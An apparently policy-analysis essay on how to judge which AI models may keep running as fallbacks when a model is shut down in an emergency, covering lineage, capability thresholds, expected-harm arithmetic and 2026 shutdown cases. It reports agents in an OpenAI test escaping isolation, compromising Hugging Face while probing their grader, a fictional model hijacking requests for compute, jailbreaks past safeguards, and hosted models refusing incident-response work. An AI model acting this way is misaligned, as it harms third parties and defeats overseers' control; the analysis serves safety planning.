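# Criteria for judging which AI model is safe enough to keep running in an AI emergency

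## Fallback models and how they are made

A fallback model is an AI model that takes over the work of a model switched off in an emergency. The model switched off is the suspect model, whose behaviour, safeguards or integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) caused the emergency. People who plan for AI emergencies have written much more about how to switch a model off than about what may run in its place.

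If a developer or a government concludes that a widely used model must stop today, someone has to decide which other models, if any, may take over its work. The candidates are the developer's other models and those of its competitors. Thousands of businesses may be sending requests to the stopped model, some of them from settings where an hour without service does harm.

The U.S. government has already forced a shutdown of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, because of their hacking abilities, according to a press release from the sponsors of a bill on AI shutdowns (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the shutdown to June 12.

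Earlier withdrawals caused less disruption. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections* that few applications depended on either one yet. They expect dependence to become a bigger problem as more people adopt models for more sensitive work, and they warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

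### How a model is made

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and outputs the probability of each word or word fragment in its vocabulary coming next. Training sets the values of a huge number of adjustable numbers in the calculation, called weights, and copying a model means copying its weights.

Training begins with random weights and so with gibberish. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's software runs through an enormous amount of text. At each position it compares the model's prediction with the fragment that really follows, and then shifts all the weights a little to reduce a quantity called the loss:

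loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the fragment at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on everything before it. The loss is zero if the model gives every real fragment a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which continues almost any text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

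Those habits come from post-training. The developer shows the base model examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises scientists' findings that developers increasingly seek improvements through post-training. Two products with the same base model can therefore differ a good deal in ability and conduct, and a fault can enter at either stage.

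Training runs crash and sometimes go wrong, so engineers save copies of the model's weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that an engineer can run or use to start a new branch of training. A commercial release is a checkpoint that the developer chose to sell.

One model can also shape another without sharing any weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), often to get a smaller, cheaper version of a large model. The student may start from random weights, but its behaviour comes from the teacher, sometimes along with traits that no reader could spot in the outputs. Synthetic data is training data written by a model rather than by people, such as practice problems with worked solutions, and it also carries something of the model that wrote it.

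All this makes one developer's models close kin as a rule. Pretraining takes months and a great deal of money, so a developer gets as many products as it can out of each base model. Its existing models are also the handiest source of data and grading for the next one. An invented family shows how quickly the relations multiply:

- A developer pretrains a base model and post-trains it into Model 1. Half a year later it gives Model 1 more post-training and sells the result as Model 1.5.
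- Model 2 gets a new base model, but Model 1.5 writes many of its practice problems and grades its answers.
- The developer then distils Model 2 into a small, cheap Model 2 Mini.

Now Model 2 has to stop. Model 2 Mini is weaker, but it learned its behaviour from Model 2 and may have the same fault. Model 1.5 is older and shares no weights with Model 2, but it wrote part of Model 2's training data. If the fault came from that data, it may have started in Model 1.5. Model 1 took no direct part in making Model 2, but Model 1.5 was built from Model 1's weights. The developer also has dozens of checkpoints of Model 2, some of which may predate the fault.

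A model's lineage consists of its starting weights, the models that wrote or graded its training data, and the environments in which it trained. A derivative model is one made from another model's weights or trained on another model's outputs. By this definition, Model 2 Mini is a derivative of Model 2, and Model 2 is a derivative of Model 1.5.

### Early proposals for a fallback

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe five kinds of "deployment corrections" that a developer can make to a dangerous model already in use: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model, typically because customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers.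 Once the weights are published, the developer cannot enforce most of these restrictions.

Fallbacks are part of the framework's preparation stage, in which developers and safety-critical customers should agree on what happens in a severe outage. The customer might stay on a short list of users who keep access, return to a previous model, or switch to ordinary software or human operators. In one example, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the current model running only for safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

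That example assumes the previous generation doesn't have the problem. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, and their entry for full market removal allows for pulling previous versions too when it is unclear whether reverting would help. They also work through a fictional case in which an instance of "Model D", asked by a user to develop an antiviral drug, hijacks other customers' requests to get itself more computing power. The company shuts Model D down and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether those models are capable of the same behaviour. It also urges the whole industry to withhold internet access from every existing model that took more than 70 percent of Model D's training compute. The case includes no derivation of the 70 percent figure, but it is one of the few rules in this literature for deciding which models may keep running and with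 which powers.

*Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI Systems*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that regulators require developers to build and test fallback systems in advance, at their own expense. It describes how GPT-4 produced nonsense for about seven hours before its developer, OpenAI, fixed it, and argues that such an outage would be unacceptable for critical services. According to the post, shutting down a widely deployed model may be very costly, but leaving it on will sometimes be worse. Developers will tend to leave a dangerous model on for too long, because they bear much of the cost of a shutdown, while a catastrophe would mostly harm everyone else. The required fallbacks are meant to make shutdown less costly.

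In the worked example, a company uses GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when the example was written, to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that instances of GPT-5 are colluding to launch their own attack. It sends a fallback notice to customers who use the model for cyberdefence and immediately routes their calls to GPT-4, with the prompts reformatted for the older model. OpenAI also becomes quicker to flag attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and the customer puts human security experts on call. GPT-5 returns to service once OpenAI has stopped the threat, analysed it and made repairs. The parties have agreed on and rehearsed every step in advance.

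The post cites as a precedent the backup power that regulators require hospitals to have. It notes two main differences. First, people may shut down an AI system on purpose, whereas they don't cut a hospital's mains power in order to switch to the generator. Second, it is not obvious what an AI system's fallback should be. The post suggests "weaker and trustworthy AI systems" as an initial answer and leaves the rest to future research.

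The second difference, a large one, is that a fault in GPT-5 might well be a reason to suspect GPT-4, whereas a fault on the grid gives a hospital no reason to suspect its generator. The post's list of open questions comes near this point. One question is whether, if the emergency is a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), the weaker model will fall to the same one. Another is what happens if potentially misaligned models have been in service for five years, so that going back to a surely safe one means giving up many generations of ability. These gaps are no surprise, since the author had spent about 15 hours on the idea and asked readers to treat it as unconfident, but they remain in the legislation that came two years later.

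### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, comes closest of these proposals to having a fallback provision. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

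The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference (running a trained model on users' requests), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

Fallback appears in a second, weaker list of things the department must only consider when it writes the rules. One is a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" whose measures match the severity and immediacy of the risk. The measures are throttling the system's speed, access or computing power; disabling or restricting a capability; suspending the system; shutting it down; and moving an operation that depends on it to "a backup system or an earlier version of such technology". The department must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It could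 consider fallbacks and still leave them out of the rules.

The emergency power does not mention fallback models. After a covered incident, such as a system's sabotage of a shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills ten people, the department may order proportionate action, which may include any of the four required abilities. That wording probably allows an order to move customers to another model, but no company would have been required to prepare for one. A company that receives an order must preserve the suspect model's weights and operating records and tell users how the order might affect them, but it has no duty to keep providing them with service.

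The bill also doesn't define "backup system" or "earlier version". In the invented family above, an earlier version of Model 2 could be last month's checkpoint, Model 1.5, or Model 1. It could even contain the same model, because the bill counts autonomous software that runs on AI as an AI system. Last month's release of an agent program would arguably be an earlier version of the technology, even if it used the same suspect weights. "Backup system" is even broader and could cover anything from a competitor's model to a human clerk taking phone calls.

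The phrase "deployment corrections" very probably comes from O'Brien and colleagues. Their 2023 list has counterparts to the bill's throttling, capability restrictions and shutdown, and their framework also includes returning to an earlier model. But the bill cites no source, and the sponsors' press release does not mention the paper. The term also appears in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), but that paper credits the 2023 paper and calls it "our report", so the same group used the term in both. If the drafters did borrow the framework, they left out its warning that earlier versions may also have to be withdrawn.

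*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, links to other kill-switch proposals: an executive order by California's governor, a Senate bill and a second House bill. It suggests that an official who is about to order a shutdown ask where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked. The suggested questions do not cover what should take over the work afterwards.

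Lieu and Moran's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed in the lame duck session, before a new Congress sits in January. If it does not pass by then, a member would have to reintroduce it.

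### The candidate criteria

Any rule that filled the gap would have to say what qualifies a model as a fallback, and the main candidate criteria are capability, timing, independent lineage and conduct. Under the capability criterion, a model qualifies if its dangerous abilities lie below the capability thresholds, the levels at which its developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The timing criterion would admit a model whose training ended before the suspect run, the training run in which investigators think the fault entered the suspect model. The independent lineage criterion would require that the fallback and suspect models share no starting weights, training environments, or models used for data-writing or grading. The conduct criterion would require good behaviour in safety tests and over a long period of ordinary service.

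## What "safe enough" means when the alternative is switching off

Before release, a developer that doubts a model's safety can hold it back, and the main cost is lost sales. In an emergency, people already depend on the service, so rejecting a fallback model also does harm. A fallback model should therefore count as safe enough when running it is expected to cause less harm than it prevents by keeping services up.

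In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses the example of an escalator to show that stopping can be dangerous. Anyone present may press the red button, but an unwarranted stop can injure the riders. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. Only seven of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

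### The comparison in numbers

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In the simplest version of the standard, a decision-maker should run the fallback model if

P(shares the fault) × P(the fault leads to harm) × size of harm < outage loss averted

The second probability is the chance of serious harm given that the fallback has the fault. Both sides must use the same unit and cover the same period, such as the week that repairs will take.

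In an invented case, running a fallback model would avert a $70 million outage loss. Investigators put the chance that it shares the suspect model's fault at 0.1, and the chance that a shared fault would lead to harm costing $2,000 million at 0.2. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $2,000 million = $40 million, which is less than the outage loss, so they should run the fallback. If they then learn that the suspect model wrote some of the fallback's training data and raise the 0.1 to 0.3, the expected harm becomes $120 million. They should then switch the fallback off, even though it has done nothing wrong in the meantime. The two options break even when the probability of a shared fault is 70 ÷ (0.2 × 2,000) = 0.175.

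A fallback can also do harm that has nothing to do with the emergency. An older model may make more mistakes, or fall for tricks that a newer one resists. This calls for another term:

P(shares the fault) × P(the fault leads to harm) × size of harm + expected unrelated harm < outage loss averted

If the unrelated harm in the invented case is 10, the total is 50 and the fallback still passes, but the break-even probability drops to 0.15.

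How much loss a fallback model averts depends on what would happen without any model. If clerks could do most of the work by hand, it averts little. But plans often overstate what people could do. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms can withstand the loss of AI services, argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". A manual process counts as a control only if the firm staffs it, practises it and keeps people who can work without the AI.

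When customers let their manual processes decay, the loss from an outage grows, so a riskier model can pass the test. The standard is still right to allow this during an emergency, because the harm of an outage is real no matter who is to blame. The problem has to be addressed before an emergency happens. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a design rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

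A model can also be safe enough to keep running for some customers but not for others. The comparison supports O'Brien and colleagues' exemption for safety-critical users, because those customers would lose the most from an outage and narrow uses give a model fewer opportunities to cause harm.

### Three grounds for trust

There are three kinds of reason to think a fallback's expected harm is low: it cannot do the harm, it would not do it, or it does not share the fault.

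The inability argument is that a model cannot do the harm because it lacks a necessary ability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. This argument supports the capability criterion. Low capability limits the worst harm a model can do. It also makes a fault less likely to lead to harm, because a weak model may try something dangerous and fail.

A model may be able to do the harm, but its behaviour in tests and in service may give reason to expect that it would not. The conduct criterion relies on this evidence. Good conduct mainly lowers the probability that a fault leads to harm, but it also lowers the expected unrelated harm. Good results in tests aimed at the particular fault may also lower the probability that the fallback shares it.

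The timing and lineage criteria are ways of showing that a model does not share the fault, so they reduce only the first probability in the formula. A very powerful model from an unrelated developer could do well on both criteria and still be a poor choice, because neither reduces the size of the harm or the expected unrelated harm.

### Which ground matters in which emergency

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in an emergency over failed misuse safeguards, the measures that keep users from getting dangerous help from a model. The government's order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.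 Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past those safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

In an emergency like this, the most important reason to judge a fallback model safe enough is that it lacks the capability to do the harm. The same prompt, or a similar one, may get past its safeguards too, and the risk then depends on how much the user gains from its answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some evidence on this. Anthropic found that several models less capable than Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

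Anthropic offered these results as evidence that the bypass was minor. But the models left running could do everything in the demonstration, so the suspension did not take that ability away from anyone. If the ability was intolerable, Opus 4.8 should have been suspended too. A better defence of the order is that the bypass might have exposed more of the underlying model's abilities than the demonstration used. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In that case, Opus 4.8 was a sensible fallback, because a complete failure of its safeguards would expose weaker abilities. The government has not published a finding that would settle how much the bypass exposed.

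Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is "capability gain", meaning how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. The size of harm in the formula should be measured the same way, so that harm attackers could do just as easily with other available tools does not count against a fallback.

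Failed safeguards also differ from other faults because a developer may be able to repair them without retraining the model. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends it to Opus 4.8, so customers already fall back on a weaker model for individual requests.

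Misbehaviour learned in training is harder to repair. An incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows what such an emergency might look like, though it does not establish where in training the behaviour came from. According to Perez, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face without any outsider tricking them into it. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer that graded them worked. OpenAI later deactivated one of the models involved, an internal prototype.

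If training produces a disposition like that, another model with some of the same training may have it too. The most important criterion for the fallback is then that it does not share the fault. Its good conduct is weaker evidence of safety than usual, because a suspect model in wide use will normally have passed its developer's tests too. Low capability still helps, because it limits the damage if the judgement about shared training is wrong.

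If someone has tampered with a model's weights, the fallback must also be free of the fault, but showing this takes different evidence. The fault entered after training, so which models a fallback was derived from matters less than who could have accessed its files. The best fallback may be a clean copy of the suspect model, if the developer can show that the copy matches a record made before the break-in. An unrelated model stored on the same compromised servers could be a worse choice.

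Attackers have already begun to target model weights. In July the security company Sysdig reported a version of the Jadepuffer ransomware that targets trained AI models on company networks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Such models are expensive to train and may have no back-up copies. The Hugging Face intrusion raised a related worry about tampering, since many organisations download their models from that platform, but the company found no evidence that its public models had been altered.

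If someone steals a model's weights without tampering with the model, the developer's copy is as safe as it was, and switching it off doesn't stop the thief from running the stolen one. A shutdown makes sense mainly if the thief could study the weights to find ways around the safeguards on the live service. That case resembles an emergency caused by failed safeguards, so the natural choice is again a fallback model that can't do the harm.

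### The floor of usefulness

A model that refuses every request is very safe but averts none of the loss from an outage. A fallback has to do enough of the suspect model's work to justify its remaining risk. In the invented case, a fallback that could handle only half the work would avert a loss of 35 instead of 70. Its expected harm of 40 would then exceed the loss it averts, even though the model is no more dangerous.

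Hugging Face faced this problem while responding to the July intrusion. Nobody had switched a model off, but the company urgently needed one and the obvious candidates were unusable for the task. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. Because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

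The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic sends Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus models, so the built-in fallback did not help much here either.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that it says would usually take days. Neither the attacker data nor the credentials in the log left its systems.

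GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the work. *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, summarises Hugging Face's later explanation of why it chose the model. GLM-5.2 can take in about a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once, which let the team analyse the attack as one continuous timeline. It scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and behind only Opus 4.8 among the models compared.

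David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued from the episode that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, said that defenders cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. But the safeguards are there to stop attackers, who in recent breaches tricked models into believing that they were doing legitimate defence work, as the reporters Soni and Singh note. Hugging Face's own disclosure says that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident".

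That advice fits the comparative standard better than a general loosening of safeguards would. A safeguard that blocks borderline requests may barely affect most customers but make the model useless to an incident responder, so the minimum usefulness has to be set separately for each service. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests a way for banks to do this. For each use, the bank picks the model from a different provider that is next best at the required ability, if the gap in Elo points is acceptable. (Elo is a rating system from chess that ranks players by their results against one another.) The substitute still needs separate operational, security, legal and risk reviews before anyone relies on it.

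### Unknown probabilities and interested parties

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities in a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13. The company announced it on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21. For much of that time, nobody could have estimated how likely a fallback was to share the suspect model's fault, because nobody had identified the suspect model. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model, which, as far as it knew, could have been GLM-5.2.

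Rough estimates can still settle some cases. In the invented example, investigators need to know only whether the probability of a shared fault is above or below 0.175. They should run the fallback if their estimates range from 0.01 to 0.1, but not if the estimates range from 0.3 to 0.9. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 leaves the question open, but the investigators at least know to look for more evidence on whether the fault is shared.

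They can also revise the decision as evidence comes in. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of U.S. organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. Stopping many models and readmitting them in stages works well when the first days of an outage do little harm, but it works badly for an emergency service.

The formula is harder to apply to very large harms. If the harm in the example were 2,000,000 instead of 2,000, the fallback would pass only if the probability of a shared fault were below 0.000175, or about one in 5,700. No study of a model's ancestry seems likely to support a number that small. For harms this large, it is more promising to show that the model could not cause them.

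Another objection is that the numbers may come from the developer, which usually knows most about the candidate models but loses revenue if they are judged too unsafe to run. That gives it an incentive to leave a suspect model on for too long, and the same incentive applies to the fallback. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company which withdraws a model may lose ground to less careful competitors. In June, Anthropic tested the rival models, judged the bypass minor and reported that a U.S. government testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. All of that may be correct, but Anthropic had two products offline at the time and therefore a commercial interest in those conclusions.

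Because the formula multiplies its terms, modest optimism about each one compounds. Suppose an honest estimate of both probabilities in the example is 0.2. The expected harm is then 80, and the fallback fails. A developer that lowers each estimate to 0.15 gets 45, and the fallback passes comfortably. Neither estimate would look dishonest by itself. Asking competitors instead would not solve the problem, because they may win the stranded customers and so have an incentive to overstate the risk.

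The best reply to both objections is that outsiders can assess the candidates before an emergency. Independent assessors can measure a model's dangerous abilities, test its conduct and trace its lineage. Customers can find out how much of their work it can do by switching to it for a while, as *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends for fallbacks generally. The main number left to estimate during the emergency is the probability of a shared fault, and assessors can prepare provisional estimates of it for a safeguard failure, for misbehaviour learned in training and for tampering.

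Some of the arrangements for this already exist. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release. But the promise covers new frontier models, and the most likely fallbacks are older or weaker. Assessors would also need the developer's training records to trace a model's lineage, so they could not be fully independent of the company they were checking.

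They would also have to keep their lists up to date. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, about a month before Hugging Face needed it, so a list drawn up that spring would not have included it.

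## Capability below the danger thresholds

When an assessor lists fallback models before an emergency, the most direct reason to include a model is that it is too weak to do the harm.

### The inability argument

This reasoning comes from work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out several kinds of argument that an AI developer could make, and the inability argument asks the least about what a model is inclined to do. Applied to a fallback model, it has four premises:

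1. The assessors know which abilities a model would need to cause serious harm.
2. If the candidate had those abilities, the assessors' tests would reveal them.
3. The tests show that the candidate lacks them.
4. The setting in which the candidate will run does not supply what it lacks.

It follows that the candidate can't cause serious harm in that setting, whatever it or its users attempt.

In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how a model could cause a catastrophe, then designs proxy tasks, which are stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to succeed, for instance on human demonstrations. The developer also has to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the model will remain incapable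 while it is in use, and that the red team can compete with users and the model itself at devising attacks.

To test whether a model could break into a power company's network, the red team might build a small imitation of the network, leave out most of the defences, and train the model on worked examples of similar break-ins. If the model still can't get into the imitation, it has little chance of getting into the real network. A model can be well below a danger threshold. In 2024, for example, Clymer and colleagues judged that GPT-4 was far from being able to smuggle out its own weights.

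*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, because developers had fairly well-established methods for showing it but not for showing the alternatives. Both that paper and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expect the argument to stop working as systems cross the danger thresholds. It should work for longer with fallback models than with new releases, because a fallback only has to do enough of the work and doesn't have to be the strongest model on the market.

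### Where developers draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the inability argument a rule. The company accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels, on the ground that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In shortened form, the two companies' main thresholds are:

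| Domain | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (nuclear and radiological weapons included) |
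| Hacking | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Can improve itself through fully automated research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; at a higher level, can replace any Google team improving AI capabilities |
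| Manipulation | None | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) also explains the threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024.

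Whether a model is "below the thresholds" therefore depends on whose thresholds are used. A model that is skilled at manipulation could be below all of OpenAI's thresholds but above one of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also tracks only abilities it can measure, so a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to test for will have no threshold. This weakens the premise that assessors know which abilities to look for.

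A model below the thresholds can also do a lot of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model that could do a hundredth of that might fall below every threshold and still do more expected harm than the outage it averts. An assessor therefore can't rely on the developer's classification alone to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep running.

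Google DeepMind has added lower "tracked" levels that partly fill this gap. One covers models that are good enough at understanding their situation and evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control. This is probably the most useful level any of the three companies has defined for an emergency over misbehaviour learned in training.

None of this specifies what a developer should run in place of a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy did. If a model lacked the safeguards its abilities required, Anthropic would replace it with one below the threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to reduce the interim risk when required safeguards were missing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the early versions also committed Anthropic to pause development and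 deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the entire policy. The change log for the rewrite and later versions does not mention the replacement rule. Anthropic says there that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. Anyone planning for an emergency should not count the 2024 rule as a current promise.

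Rules for halting development are more common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, finds them in eight developers' policies. A halt keeps a new model from becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't give customers of an existing model another one to switch to.

### Choosing the weaker model by subject

Anthropic's products already fall back on weaker models for individual requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how this works for Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5. Classifiers check every request and everything the model reads with it, including files and web results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. What happens after a classifier flags something depends on the subject.

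| Flagged subject | User chose Opus 5 | User chose Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 takes over | Opus 4.8 takes over |
| Biology with dangerous uses, such as some virology | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 takes over |
| Some work on building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 takes over |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

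Anthropic uses Opus 5 as a fallback for biology requests that it withholds from Opus 5.5, because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. In hacking, Anthropic considers Opus 5 enough of an advance on Opus 4.8 that it sends the riskier requests to the older model. Whether a model is below the threshold therefore depends on the domain, and the model as a whole is below it only if it is below it in every domain that matters.

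OpenAI's models also reached the danger thresholds for biology and hacking at different times. ChatGPT Agent was rated High in biology in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI did not treat any model as High in hacking until February 2026.

Stopping a whole model is harder than rerouting single requests because all of its work has to move to other models. If Opus 5.5 had to stop, Opus 5 could take over most of its work, but only with Opus 5's own classifiers running and Opus 4.8 handling hacking requests. If the emergency were a failure of those classifiers, Opus 5 would no longer be a good choice for customers who could use it for hacking. Opus 4.8 would be safer for them, even though it is worse at all their other work.

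Unlike rerouting, a shutdown has the advantage of keeping every request from the stronger model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities that caused the trouble in June. The classifier detects such requests and sends them elsewhere, but a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones.

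Another limit of the live system is that it switches models by default only in Anthropic's own apps. Businesses whose software calls the models through the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. Even when a request falls back to Opus 4.8, that model may block it too.

### The suspension of June 2026

The government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them, and left Opus 4.8 running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of U.S. export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

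The order gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic said that the technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, they would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

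*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Others saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The government did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot be sure that it was applying a capability threshold at all.

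The exploit demonstration could not show which models were too capable to keep running. Even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it, and a task that every candidate can do is useless for choosing among them. To justify stopping Fable 5 and keeping Opus 4.8 on grounds of capability, assessors would need tasks that the underlying model of Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, with the safeguards of both switched off.

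They would also have to settle on a baseline for what attackers can already do without the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used the online resources of 2023, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached one of those levels, it considers whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with the models then on the market, the most permissive of the four baselines.

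Nearly every useful model will eventually exceed a danger threshold set against a fixed baseline. A moving baseline raises the threshold whenever a developer releases a stronger model. According to Tech Brew's *A fabled return*, by early July a Chinese model had reportedly matched Mythos on certain hacking tasks, such as finding bugs. Measured against that model, Mythos 5 would have counted as less dangerous at those tasks even though it hadn't changed.

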